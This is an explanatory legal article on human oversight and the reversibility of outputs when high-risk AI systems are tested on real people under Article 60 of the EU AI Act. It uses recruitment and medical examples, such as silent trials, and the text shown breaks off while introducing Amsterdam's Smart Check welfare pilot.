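# Human oversight and reversible outputs in real-world tests of AI systems under the EU AI Act

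## What a real-world test is and which conditions it must meet

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a loan, or harm their health. The Act also lets a company test such a system on real people before putting it on the market, but only if the company meets eleven conditions. Two of these concern human control. Suitably qualified people must effectively oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

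Suppose an employer has several hundred applications for a handful of posts and agrees to try a software company's unreleased system on live vacancies for three months. The system reads each application and recommends whom to interview. In the second week it recommends rejecting a well-qualified applicant, perhaps because it misreads a gap in her employment history, and a busy recruiter follows the recommendation. Who may overrule the system, and does that person have the time and the standing to do it? What happens to the applicant once the rejection has gone out and the interviews have begun?

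The answers depend partly on who holds which legal role. In *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, the main provision on these tests, the software company is the provider, the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Before then it is a "prospective provider", with the same duties. The employer is the deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority. An employer that commissioned a screening system for itself would be both provider and deployer. The applicants are subjects, natural persons who take part in the test. The market surveillance authority, which polices products in its country, has to approve the test.

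A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

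### The definition

Under Article 3(57), a test in real-world conditions is temporary, uses the AI system for the purpose its provider intends, and takes place outside any laboratory or simulation. The employer's three-month trial on live vacancies meets these conditions, but a run on invented CVs does not. The testing must also aim to gather "reliable and robust data" and to check whether the system conforms to the Act. A trial run mainly to process applications more cheaply would fit that aim badly, although the Act has no explicit test of motive.

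Under the last part of the definition, which matters most to the provider, a real-world test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the test meets all the conditions of Article 57 (on regulatory sandboxes) or Article 60. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. Without the exception, giving the screening system to an employer for use on real vacancies would very likely count as putting it into service. Most of a provider's duties under the Act begin at that point, including the duty to show that the system conforms. The exception lets the provider collect the evidence first, but a provider that breaks any of the conditions risks losing the exception.

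### The eleven conditions

Article 60(4) permits a test "only where all of the following conditions are met". In short form they are:

- (a) The provider has drawn up a testing plan and submitted it to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the test will take place.
- (b) The authority has approved the test and the plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not recognise tacit approval.
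- (c) The provider has registered the test under a single EU-wide identification number, with separate arrangements for law enforcement, migration, border control and critical infrastructure.
- (d) The provider has an establishment in the EU or has appointed a legal representative who does.
- (e) Data from the test goes to countries outside the EU only under the safeguards of EU law.
- (f) The test lasts no longer than its objectives require and at most six months. The provider may extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.
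- (g) Subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability have appropriate protection.
- (h) Any deployer taking part has received the instructions for use and all information relevant to its decision to join, and has signed an agreement with the provider on who does what.
- (i) The subjects have given informed consent. In law enforcement, where asking for consent would make the test impossible, the test must have no negative effect on the subjects, and their personal data must go afterwards.
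- (j) The provider and the deployers effectively oversee the test through qualified people.
- (k) It is possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs effectively.

A test must meet all the conditions, and strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. Providers are most likely to go wrong on consent. An applicant who has agreed to take part may withdraw at any time, without giving a reason and without suffering for it, and may have her personal data deleted. But under Article 60(5) her withdrawal does not affect "the activities already carried out". If the system's recommendation has already lost her an interview, withdrawing will not get it back. Only point (k) of Article 60(4) deals with that, by requiring that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded.

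Point (j) requires that the people who oversee the test as a whole be "suitably qualified" in the relevant field and have the necessary "capacity, training and authority". In the recruitment test, this seems to rule out an engineer who knows nothing about hiring and a junior recruiter whom no manager would back in overruling the system. This duty is separate from Article 14, which concerns how a provider designs a high-risk system so that people can oversee it in use.

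Point (k) requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". Disregarding an output means deciding or acting as if the system had never given it, as when the recruiter puts the applicant on the interview list despite her low score. Reversing an output means undoing it and the effects it has already had, which here means withdrawing the rejection and interviewing her while a post is still open. The "and" means that both must be possible, so an employer whose recruiters are free to ignore the system but who cannot bring back someone already rejected has met only half of the condition. The words "can be" require only the capability, so nobody has to reverse an output that was right.

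According to *Recital 141* of the EU AI Act, part of the non-binding preamble, the European Parliament and the Council wanted to speed up the development of high-risk systems by letting providers test them without joining a regulatory sandbox. Because such tests can affect individuals, the legislators attached guarantees, including oversight by "competent personnel" and, as an additional safeguard, outputs that people can reverse and disregard. Both duties depend on the word "effectively", which neither the recital nor Article 60 defines.

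Other limits apply in addition to the listed conditions. A test cannot make a prohibited practice lawful, so a system that falls under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces cannot be tested this way. Any ethical review that EU or national law requires must still take place. The provider is also liable, under the ordinary liability rules, for damage it causes during the test. A wrongly rejected applicant may therefore be able to claim compensation, but that would not give them the interview they missed.

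### Three legal routes

Article 60 covers tests outside a regulatory sandbox. It originally applied only to the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the medical device regulations. Tests of those products must meet the Act's conditions as well as any requirements in the product law. For example, a company trying out diagnostic software in a hospital must still follow any testing rules in medical device law.

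The same amendment made it less clear which authority is in charge. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, now has exclusive competence to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not recruitment. If the company that built the screening system had also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the system with the powers of a market surveillance authority. Presumably the testing plan would then go to the Office as well. Article 60 still refers only to the authority in the Member State where the test takes place, so it would be sensible for such a provider to ask both authorities before submitting a plan.

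The second route is a regulatory sandbox, where a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. A sandbox project may include a real-world test. Since the amendment, the sandbox plan must include the real-world testing plan, so the provider does not need a separate document.

Article 76(2) of the EU AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to verify compliance with Article 60 when a test takes place in a sandbox, even though Article 60's title refers to testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes". The authorities may allow departures from only two of its conditions, point (f), which limits the test's duration, and point (g), which protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. They cannot use this provision to waive points (j) and (k), which cover oversight and reversibility.

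At least some of Article 60's conditions seem to apply in a sandbox, because otherwise there would have been no need for a power to relax two of them. A provider could still argue that a sandbox test needs to satisfy only Article 57, since the definition in Article 3(57) refers to the conditions in Article 57 *or* Article 60, but this reading seems weak.

The third route is Article 60a, which the 2026 amendment created for products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. The same amendment moved machinery into Section B. This route exists only in Member States that choose to adopt a testing framework for it. The framework must carry over certain conditions from Article 60, including point (j) but not point (k).

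The employer and the software company can use only the first two routes. In some countries they may be able to use only the first, because Member States have until August 2027 to get a sandbox running.

### When the rules apply

The amendment entered into force a few days before Article 60 began to apply, so the article has applied to both Annex III uses and Section A products from the start, as Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records. The main requirements for high-risk systems start to apply much later.

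| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force, extending Article 60 to Section A products and creating Article 60a |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 60 starts to apply, together with the authorities' powers in Article 76 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every Member State to have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | The main high-risk requirements start to apply to Annex III uses, including recruitment |
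| 2 August 2028 | The main high-risk requirements start to apply to products under Annex I |

The legislators postponed the last two dates because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The original date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. The date for products moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

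This leaves sixteen months in which a provider can test a recruitment system under Article 60 before the requirements it is testing against bind anyone. It also has to test mostly without harmonised standards, the technical specifications that give a presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then, and the others were still in development.

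Article 60 already applies to "high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The sensible reading is that the list in Annex III determines for now which systems Article 60 covers, since any other reading would leave Article 60 in force with nothing to apply to. On this reading, a provider testing a CV-screening system today needs to meet all eleven conditions.

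The gap may also weaken the incentive to test, because testing under Article 60 is optional and, for now, a company that tests first faces stricter rules on human control than one that doesn't. On the face of it, a provider could put its recruitment system on the market before December 2027 without meeting the main high-risk requirements. Under the amended Article 111, those requirements would apply to the system later only if its design changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would apply whether or not the provider tested first.

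### Whether a human in the loop takes a system out of the regime

A recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only advises and a recruiter makes every decision, because classification starts from what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the structure of Article 6, under which a system is high-risk if it falls into one of the use cases in Annex III. Point (k) of Article 60(4) covers recommendations as well as decisions, so the testing rules allow for systems that only advise. On this reading, having a recruiter review each recommendation helps the employer meet the conditions but does not exempt the employer from them.

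Under Article 6(3), a system used in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment before placing the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. A system that recommends which applicants to reject seems unlikely to qualify.

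How far providers can rely on the guidelines is less certain. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission missed its original deadline of February 2026 and released the draft for public consultation on 19 May. The Commission's page presents the text as a draft, and no final version appears to have been reported since, though one may exist. A provider who wants to rely on the guidelines or argue against them should check their status with the market surveillance authority before submitting a testing plan.

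## How the duties differ from laboratory testing and from ordinary use

Points (j) and (k) apply only while a high-risk system is in a real-world test. The AI Act imposes no comparable duty in laboratory testing. Once a deployer uses the finished system in its everyday work, Articles 14 and 26 govern human control instead, and their requirements differ slightly. A provider therefore needs to know which situation it is in, but the Act does not make this clear for some common kinds of pilot.

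### In the laboratory

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but "[t]esting in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion" (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the original law). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the text, shows that the 2026 amendment left both rules unchanged. The software company from the recruitment example can therefore test its system on invented CVs in its own offices with no time limit, testing plan, approval or overseer.

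Other EU law still applies. For a CV-screening system, this mostly means data protection law, because real CVs contain personal data even if nobody sees the scores. An employer that collected applications to fill posts cannot simply hand them to a software developer. Recital 25 of the Act, reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer, adds that researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

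Checking for bias may require especially sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The EU's amending regulation put the rule on using such data into a new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally process it to detect and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider must delete the data once the bias is corrected. According to the recitals, the legislators wanted providers to be able to do this work in preparation for the high-risk requirements, and much of that preparation will presumably happen in the laboratory.

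Article 9, on risk management, also affects laboratory work indirectly. Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider will have to test it "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The software company might decide in advance that the system must shortlist at least 95 of every 100 applicants whom experienced recruiters would have interviewed. Article 9(7) allows a provider to include a real-world test in this testing but does not require one. Article 9 does not bind providers yet, because it starts to apply together with the other main high-risk requirements. But a company that picks its thresholds after seeing the results will have trouble using those results later to show conformity.

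Developers have no duty to make laboratory outputs reversible, because those outputs reach nobody. If the system wrongly rejects an invented applicant, the only consequence is an error in the developer's records. This holds only while the outputs stay in the laboratory. If the developer runs real applications through the system and sends an employer a list of promising names, and the employer starts phoning them, the outputs are affecting real people. The developer can then no longer confidently rely on the exclusion for laboratory testing.

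### In ordinary use

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 14(4), the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
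- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or otherwise disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which analysed the Act shortly before its final approval, links these abilities to general conditions for effective oversight. Points (a) and (c) concern what the overseer knows, while points (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can change. An overseer needs both, since a recruiter can help a wrongly rejected applicant only if they notice the error and can change the decision.

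For recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4) into questions that a provider or employer can answer. These include whether overseers can change outputs outside predefined exceptions, such as by adjusting a ranking or correcting a CV that the system parsed wrongly, and whether more than one person oversees each case.

The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

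Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Commission's first proposal did not include this duty. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), users of a system, now called deployers, would only have had to follow the provider's instructions, and the proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in its recitals. An earlier, leaked draft would have required measures to ensure that overseers could decline to use an output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The final Article 26(2) contains no such explicit protection for the recruiter who ignores the system.

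### What is different in a test

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, while point (j) concerns the conduct of the test. A provider can meet most of Article 14 before anybody uses the system, by supplying suitable screens, controls and instructions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the law on human oversight, notes that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. Point (j) requires people to actually oversee the test. If recruiters have no time to press the override button, the system might still pass a design review, but a test that relied on that button for oversight would fail point (j).

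The difference would be smaller if authorities applied Article 14 strictly. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific context. A provider that had to pass such an experiment would need much the same evidence as one that had to show effective oversight of a real-world test.

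Article 26(2) resembles point (j) more closely because it concerns the people who do the overseeing, but it binds only the deployer. In a real-world test the provider must oversee as well, so the software company cannot leave all the oversight to the employer's recruiters.

A real-world test is partly meant to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The override controls may therefore be under test themselves, and relying on them alone to protect the subjects would be unwise. If the control that restores a rejected applicant fails, the applicant loses her interview, even though the failure is useful for the provider to discover. A recruiter who keeps the original applications and a separate list of everyone rejected can correct the mistake without using the system.

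Unlike point (k), Article 14 also adjusts to risk. Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". This flexibility can justify less human intervention as well as more. Guidance endorsed jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of national representatives, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical system (MDCG, 2025). Under the guidance, the software should not let a person intervene at a critical point in the operation if the interruption would put the patient at risk. A provider can defend that restriction as proportionate under Article 14. Point (k) has no such qualifier, so a provider testing the same system would find the restriction harder to defend.

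A provider could reply that the word "effectively" leaves room for judgement and that proportionality is a general principle of EU law. This seems a fair argument about how to reverse an output. An authority might reasonably accept a phone call and a corrected spreadsheet for a minor error but demand much more where someone could lose a job. The argument is weaker as a justification for using outputs that nobody can reverse.

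Finally, point (k) concerns the outputs themselves, whoever is overseeing them. Article 14(4)(d) gives the overseer a choice of responses, joined by "or", so a recruiter with full authority to overrule every new recommendation would satisfy it. Point (k) also requires a way to reverse earlier recommendations. The employer must be able to undo the effects of a mistake regardless of who finds it, whether an applicant complains or an engineer at the software company discovers that the system misread every CV in a certain file format.

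| | Laboratory test | Real-world test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Excluded by Article 2(8); data protection law still applies | Article 60 | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Who may act on the outputs | Nobody | The deployer's staff, if the design allows it | The deployer's staff |
| Who is responsible for oversight | Nobody under the Act | Provider and deployer | Provider for the design, deployer for assigning people |
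| What must be possible | Nothing specific | Reversing and disregarding the outputs | Disregarding, overriding or reversing them, as appropriate and proportionate |
| Stop function | Not required | Not mentioned in points (j) and (k) | Article 14(4)(e), as appropriate and proportionate |
| Check by two people | Not required | Not mentioned in Article 60(4) | Remote biometric identification only, with exceptions |
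| Approval by the market surveillance authority | No | Yes, although silence can count as approval | No, although some systems need a third-party assessment |
| Consent under the Act | No | Yes, with an exception for law enforcement | No |
| When the rules apply | Not applicable | Since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Five cases near the boundary

The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" but does not define "real-world conditions". *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that readers must infer the meaning from the surrounding provisions, even though it determines when a project leaves the laboratory and comes under the Act. The main clues in the Article 3(57) definition are the intended purpose and the setting outside a laboratory or simulation. There appears to be no official guidance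 on applying them to the cases below, so the answers are interpretations of the text.

The employer gives the software company last year's applications, and the company compares the system's recommendations with the recruiters' decisions. This is very probably a laboratory test, even though the applicants are real people and the system is doing what its provider built it for. The definition of real-world testing requires real-world conditions as well as an intended purpose, and here the company is simulating a selection process that has already ended. The classification could change if the employer used the results. Some of last year's applicants now work there, and a manager who learns that the system would have rejected one of them may treat that person differently. The simplest precaution is to keep individual scores from the employer.

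In a mock-up, the company recruits fifty volunteers to apply for an invented job and has recruiters use the system to choose among them. The people are real, but the environment is simulated, so Article 2(8) should cover the test. A medical mock-up can be less clear. If a diagnostic system examines volunteers' own skin and they hear that it has found a possible melanoma, the result matters to them even though the setting is artificial. Meszaros and colleagues also describe a way to abuse this category, in which developers say they are running a simulation but regularly feed in small amounts of live data. The more the live data determines what happens, the harder it is to call the environment simulated.

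A hospital might run a diagnostic system on current patients' scans but hide the outputs from everyone who treats them. Meszaros and colleagues think this may be a real-world test, depending on the system's intended purpose. If the provider designed the system for diagnosis, running it on current patients may count as testing it for that purpose, even if no clinician sees a result. If the developers are only checking the hardware, data transfer or robustness to noise, they may still be in the development phase.

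The definition's wording supports this view, since it does not require anyone to see or act on the outputs. But there is a reasonable argument against it. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". A system meant to advise radiologists is arguably not being put to that use if no radiologist receives its advice. Point (k) would also have very little effect in such a test, because nobody can act on an output they never see. This might suggest that the legislators had tests with visible outputs in mind.

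It seems safer to treat silent running as a real-world test whenever the system is assessing live cases for the purpose it will eventually serve. Consent and the time limit in Article 60 also protect patients whose data a company is using, so these conditions may still apply even if another is easy to meet. Sending the data to the developer's premises and computing the predictions there probably makes no difference. Meszaros and colleagues list that arrangement among several hypothetical ways of circumventing the Act. A provider that wants to treat a silent run as laboratory work should ask the market surveillance authority first, because otherwise it may find out later that it has run an unapproved test on patients.

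EU medical device law has its own rules for clinical studies. MDCG took the view that a clinical investigation of a high-risk AI device is also real-world testing under the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* (2025), concluded that manufacturers could run such studies under device law without meeting all the AI Act's obligations, and that Article 60's safeguards should be interpreted within the oversight structures of device law. Both texts date from June 2025, before the amendment brought medical devices within Article 60. A hospital should therefore not rely on the 2025 guidance to justify leaving points (j) and (k) out of its plan.

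Whether a pilot confined to staff is a real-world test depends largely on what the staff are doing. If recruiters try out the system on invented applications, the pilot is a mock-up. If the employer uses it to choose which of its own employees to promote, the employees are subjects and the effects are real. Such a pilot is very likely a real-world test. The employer might argue that it is still internal development because no customer has received the system, but the definition of a real-world test has no exception for employees, and under Article 3(11) putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

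Pilots involving staff may need more care than those involving the public. Consent under the Act must be freely given, and an employee may find it hard to refuse her employer. Article 2(11) also lets Member States keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so the company needs to check national employment law.

In a **live pilot with effects**, the employer uses the system's recommendations to choose whom to interview for real vacancies. The pilot is a real-world test if it is temporary and aims to gather data and check conformity. Otherwise it is probably ordinary use, and on any reading it is not laboratory work. Calling it research is unlikely to exempt it from the Act, because Article 2(6) covers systems developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development, which excludes a product in development for sale.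 Meszaros and colleagues conclude that even a university that buys a commercial diagnostic system and uses it only for research falls outside the exemption, because the developer did not build the system solely for research.

Article 60 may not protect patients when a system is tested on them outside the EU and its outputs stay there. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a Belgian company that collects data to train a model and then hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. They think such strategies for avoiding the Act are unlikely to succeed, because it applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the system is located. That reasoning is convincing when a system hosted in India produces outputs about patients in Belgium, but less convincing in their own example, where the patients and the outputs are both in India.

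### Testing before the ordinary rules apply

For now, a provider must follow the rules for tests but not those for ordinary use, because points (j) and (k) already apply and Articles 9, 14 and 26 do not. Testing a system may therefore be more demanding than selling it.

In January 2027, a company that wants to test a recruitment system with an employer for three months under Article 60 needs an approved plan, the applicants' consent, qualified overseers on both sides and a way to reverse every output. If another company sells an equally good system to the same employer straight away, the AI Act does not yet require the system to have an override function or the employer to assign anyone to oversee it. The requirements for human control are therefore stricter for testing than for marketing at that point. This is an inference from the dates and the text, and the legislators do not appear to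 have stated it as an aim.

The company that tests may also lose a longer-term advantage, the exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market before the December 2027 deadline. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption applies to the type and model. If the provider lawfully placed a single unit on the market in time, it can go on selling more units of that type and model without further obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A test that meets the conditions of Article 60 does not count as a first sale, so a company that begins a six-month test in July 2027 and waits for the results will miss the December deadline and must comply in full. A competitor that skips the test and makes its first sale in November can keep selling the unchanged system.

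This advantage is limited because companies often update AI systems, and a significant change in design ends the exemption. Medical devices are different because device law already requires clinical evidence before marketing, and a device that counts as high-risk under the AI Act also needs a third-party assessment. The gap matters most for Annex III uses such as recruitment, which require no comparable product approval.

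A provider might also try to avoid Article 60 by calling its pilot a product launch. That label may be accurate if the employer pays for a licence with no end date and the provider is not using the arrangement to check conformity. If the licence lasts three months and the provider is collecting data to decide whether the system is ready, an authority would have good reason to treat the pilot as a test, whatever the contract calls it. The Act gives little guidance on cases between these two, and until December 2027 the provider has an incentive to call the pilot a launch.

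A test that fails the conditions risks counting as putting the system into service, but this usual consequence is weaker for a recruitment system because the main high-risk duties do not yet apply. The provider would still have breached Article 60. Article 99 requires Member States to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, and the new Article 75c allows the AI Office to fine providers of systems it supervises for breaching any applicable provision.

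People affected by a system sold in the meantime have to rely mostly on other law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites the revised Product Liability Directive, which Member States must transpose by 9 December 2026. The directive gives claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that a product was defective or caused the damage. This could help a patient injured by a diagnostic system, but it would probably do little for a rejected job applicant, because the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, not a lost chance of employment.

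*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on compliance will follow the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The amended Article 96 asks for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover human oversight in ordinary use. It does not ask for guidelines on Article 60, so the two testing duties may not get guidance of their own. Once the guidelines on Article 14 appear, they will probably be the best available indication of what "effectively" means in a test, but because the wording differs, following them would not guarantee compliance with point (k).

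Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whether the human fallback is real "is settled, if at all, by contract". An employer that buys a recruitment system before then can ask for much of what Article 60 would have given it in a test: recruiters who may overrule the system, records of every recommendation, and a procedure for reopening a rejection while the post is still vacant. Applicants are not parties to that contract, so they depend on the employer to ask for these terms.

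## Deciding how much effect the outputs may have

Before a provider appoints overseers or plans how to undo mistakes, it has to decide how the system's outputs can affect the subjects. In a test of a recruitment system, a recommendation that no recruiter sees cannot stop an applicant from getting an interview, so the overseers have little to monitor. If the same recommendation automatically sends out a rejection, they can only catch a mistake after the applicant has read the rejection. Points (j) and (k) of Article 60(4) are then much harder to meet, even though the software is the same.

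The Act leaves this choice to the provider and contains no scale for it. The options fall roughly into five levels, in order of increasing effect:

1. Silent running: the system processes live cases, but nobody who decides or acts on them sees its outputs.
2. Output after the decision: staff see the output only once they have made and recorded their own decision.
3. Advice before the decision: staff see the output first and then decide.
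4. Delayed automatic effect: the output takes effect after a waiting period unless someone stops it.
5. Immediate automatic effect: the output takes effect at once.

A sensible default is to give the outputs the lowest level of effect needed to answer the question being tested. Article 60 of the EU AI Act does not state this as a rule, but it fits Recital 141's aim of minimising risks.

### What each level can show and whom it can harm

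**Silent running** shows whether the system works on live cases. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent running adds checks that go beyond a test on old data, such as whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. It cannot show how people respond to the outputs, because they never see them. For the same reason, it cannot directly establish that a system reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out.

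The obvious danger to subjects in a silent test is a leak, such as a recruiter seeing a score, but hiding an output can also do harm. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment may withhold information doctors could have acted on, which complicates informed consent. Before the test starts, a hospital therefore needs a rule for when an overseer may reveal an output, and a clinician with the authority to apply it. In a recruitment test, which should follow Article 60 even if it is silent, overseers mostly need to control who can open the outputs and check the access logs.

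*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a test at Singapore General Hospital in which five nurses and five junior doctors saw a chatbot's **output after the decision**. They worked in a clinic for patients awaiting surgery and made their decisions as usual, consulting a senior doctor when necessary, before putting their questions to the chatbot. They then recorded whether its recommendations matched those they had reached with the senior doctor. A test like this shows how often the system and the staff disagree, and the staff can explain why, but it cannot show whether they would have followed a wrong answer.

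This arrangement protects subjects only if the decision is final. If a recruiter may revise it after seeing the output, the output is advice, even though the recruiter's first opinion is on record. People also do not always follow the prescribed order. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Six doctors, all in the second-opinion group, did not follow the procedure in every case, for example because they gave the AI system the case description without their own answer. Software that locks the output until the recruiter has saved a decision would be safer than an instruction to decide first.

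The overseers should be able to verify that order from timestamps. They also need a rule for outputs that expose a human mistake. Suppose the system recommends inviting an applicant whom a recruiter has just rejected after overlooking her degree. Leaving the rejection in place to avoid affecting the test data would be hard to defend. A second recruiter could reopen the case, and the company could leave it out of the analysis. A recruiter who has watched the system mark down applicants for career gaps for weeks may also start doing the same, which is a less visible risk.

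**Advice before the decision** is the first level at which a provider can learn whether people catch the system's mistakes and whether the system saves them time. It is also the first at which a wrong output can routinely harm a subject, because the person deciding may follow it due to automation bias or a long queue. Overseers need the original application, enough time to read it, and the authority to decide against the system. They also need a record of what the system recommended, because without one nobody can later find the decisions that a faulty output influenced.

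With a **delayed automatic effect**, the provider can measure how many wrong outputs people stop within the waiting period. The danger is that outputs take effect even if nobody has reviewed them. If the only overseer is ill for two days, every pending rejection goes out. Overseers must be able to see everything in the queue, stop one output or all of them, and extend the period. They must also have enough time to review the queue, since 40 applications at ten minutes each take nearly seven hours. Letting unreviewed outputs expire would be much safer, but the system would then only be giving advice.

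Giving outputs an **immediate automatic effect** shows how the system performs when no one reviews them first, which no lower level of effect can fully reproduce. But every harmful mistake reaches a subject before an overseer can step in, so overseers must be able to find mistakes quickly, stop further outputs, and undo the effects completely.

Most such tests probably could not meet point (k), because once the system has sent a rejection, people can disregard it only in later decisions. The condition seems easiest to meet where the effect is slight, for example where the system changes the order of files in a queue that no recruiter has opened yet. Article 22 of the GDPR is a further obstacle for both automatic levels, because it restricts decisions with significant effects that are based solely on automated processing.

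### What silent trials in medicine have measured

Most experience with silent running comes from medicine. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a scoping review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, discuss what appears to be the same review, by Tikhomirov and colleagues. That review found large differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. The Singapore test shows the problem with terminology, because it was called a "silent deployment" even though staff read the chatbot's answers. A provider that cites a silent trial as evidence should therefore say who saw the outputs, and when.

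*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical example, in which a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and compared them with the actual lengths of stay. The comparison used accuracy, precision, sensitivity and a score that combines the last two, all of which measure the model's performance.

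Silent trials can catch serious failures. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which children had an obstructed kidney. Its AUC, a measure on which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases. Doctors using the model from the first day would therefore have received advice no better than chance. The AUC recovered after the team made corrections.

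The same study shows a limit of this method. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. The problem is worse in a recruitment test, because the company can compare the system's recommendations with the recruiters' decisions but never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done in an interview.

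There is much less evidence about users. Neither Campanella and colleagues nor El Arab and colleagues say how many of the 75 evaluations studied the people who would use the system, and a strictly silent trial offers little opportunity to study them. In their own review of 18 studies of clinical AI after development, El Arab and colleagues conclude that silent trials can show how a system behaves locally in real time but cannot by themselves establish how clinicians and the system interact in routine care. A good silent trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the recruiters in a later test will notice a bad recommendation.

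### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam tested a welfare system first without consequences for applicants and then on live applications. The pilot was in 2023, before Article 60 applied, but it is unusually well documented. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the journalists' tests on personal data that it could not legally share.

The system, Smart Check, predicted which applications for welfare benefits deserved an investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

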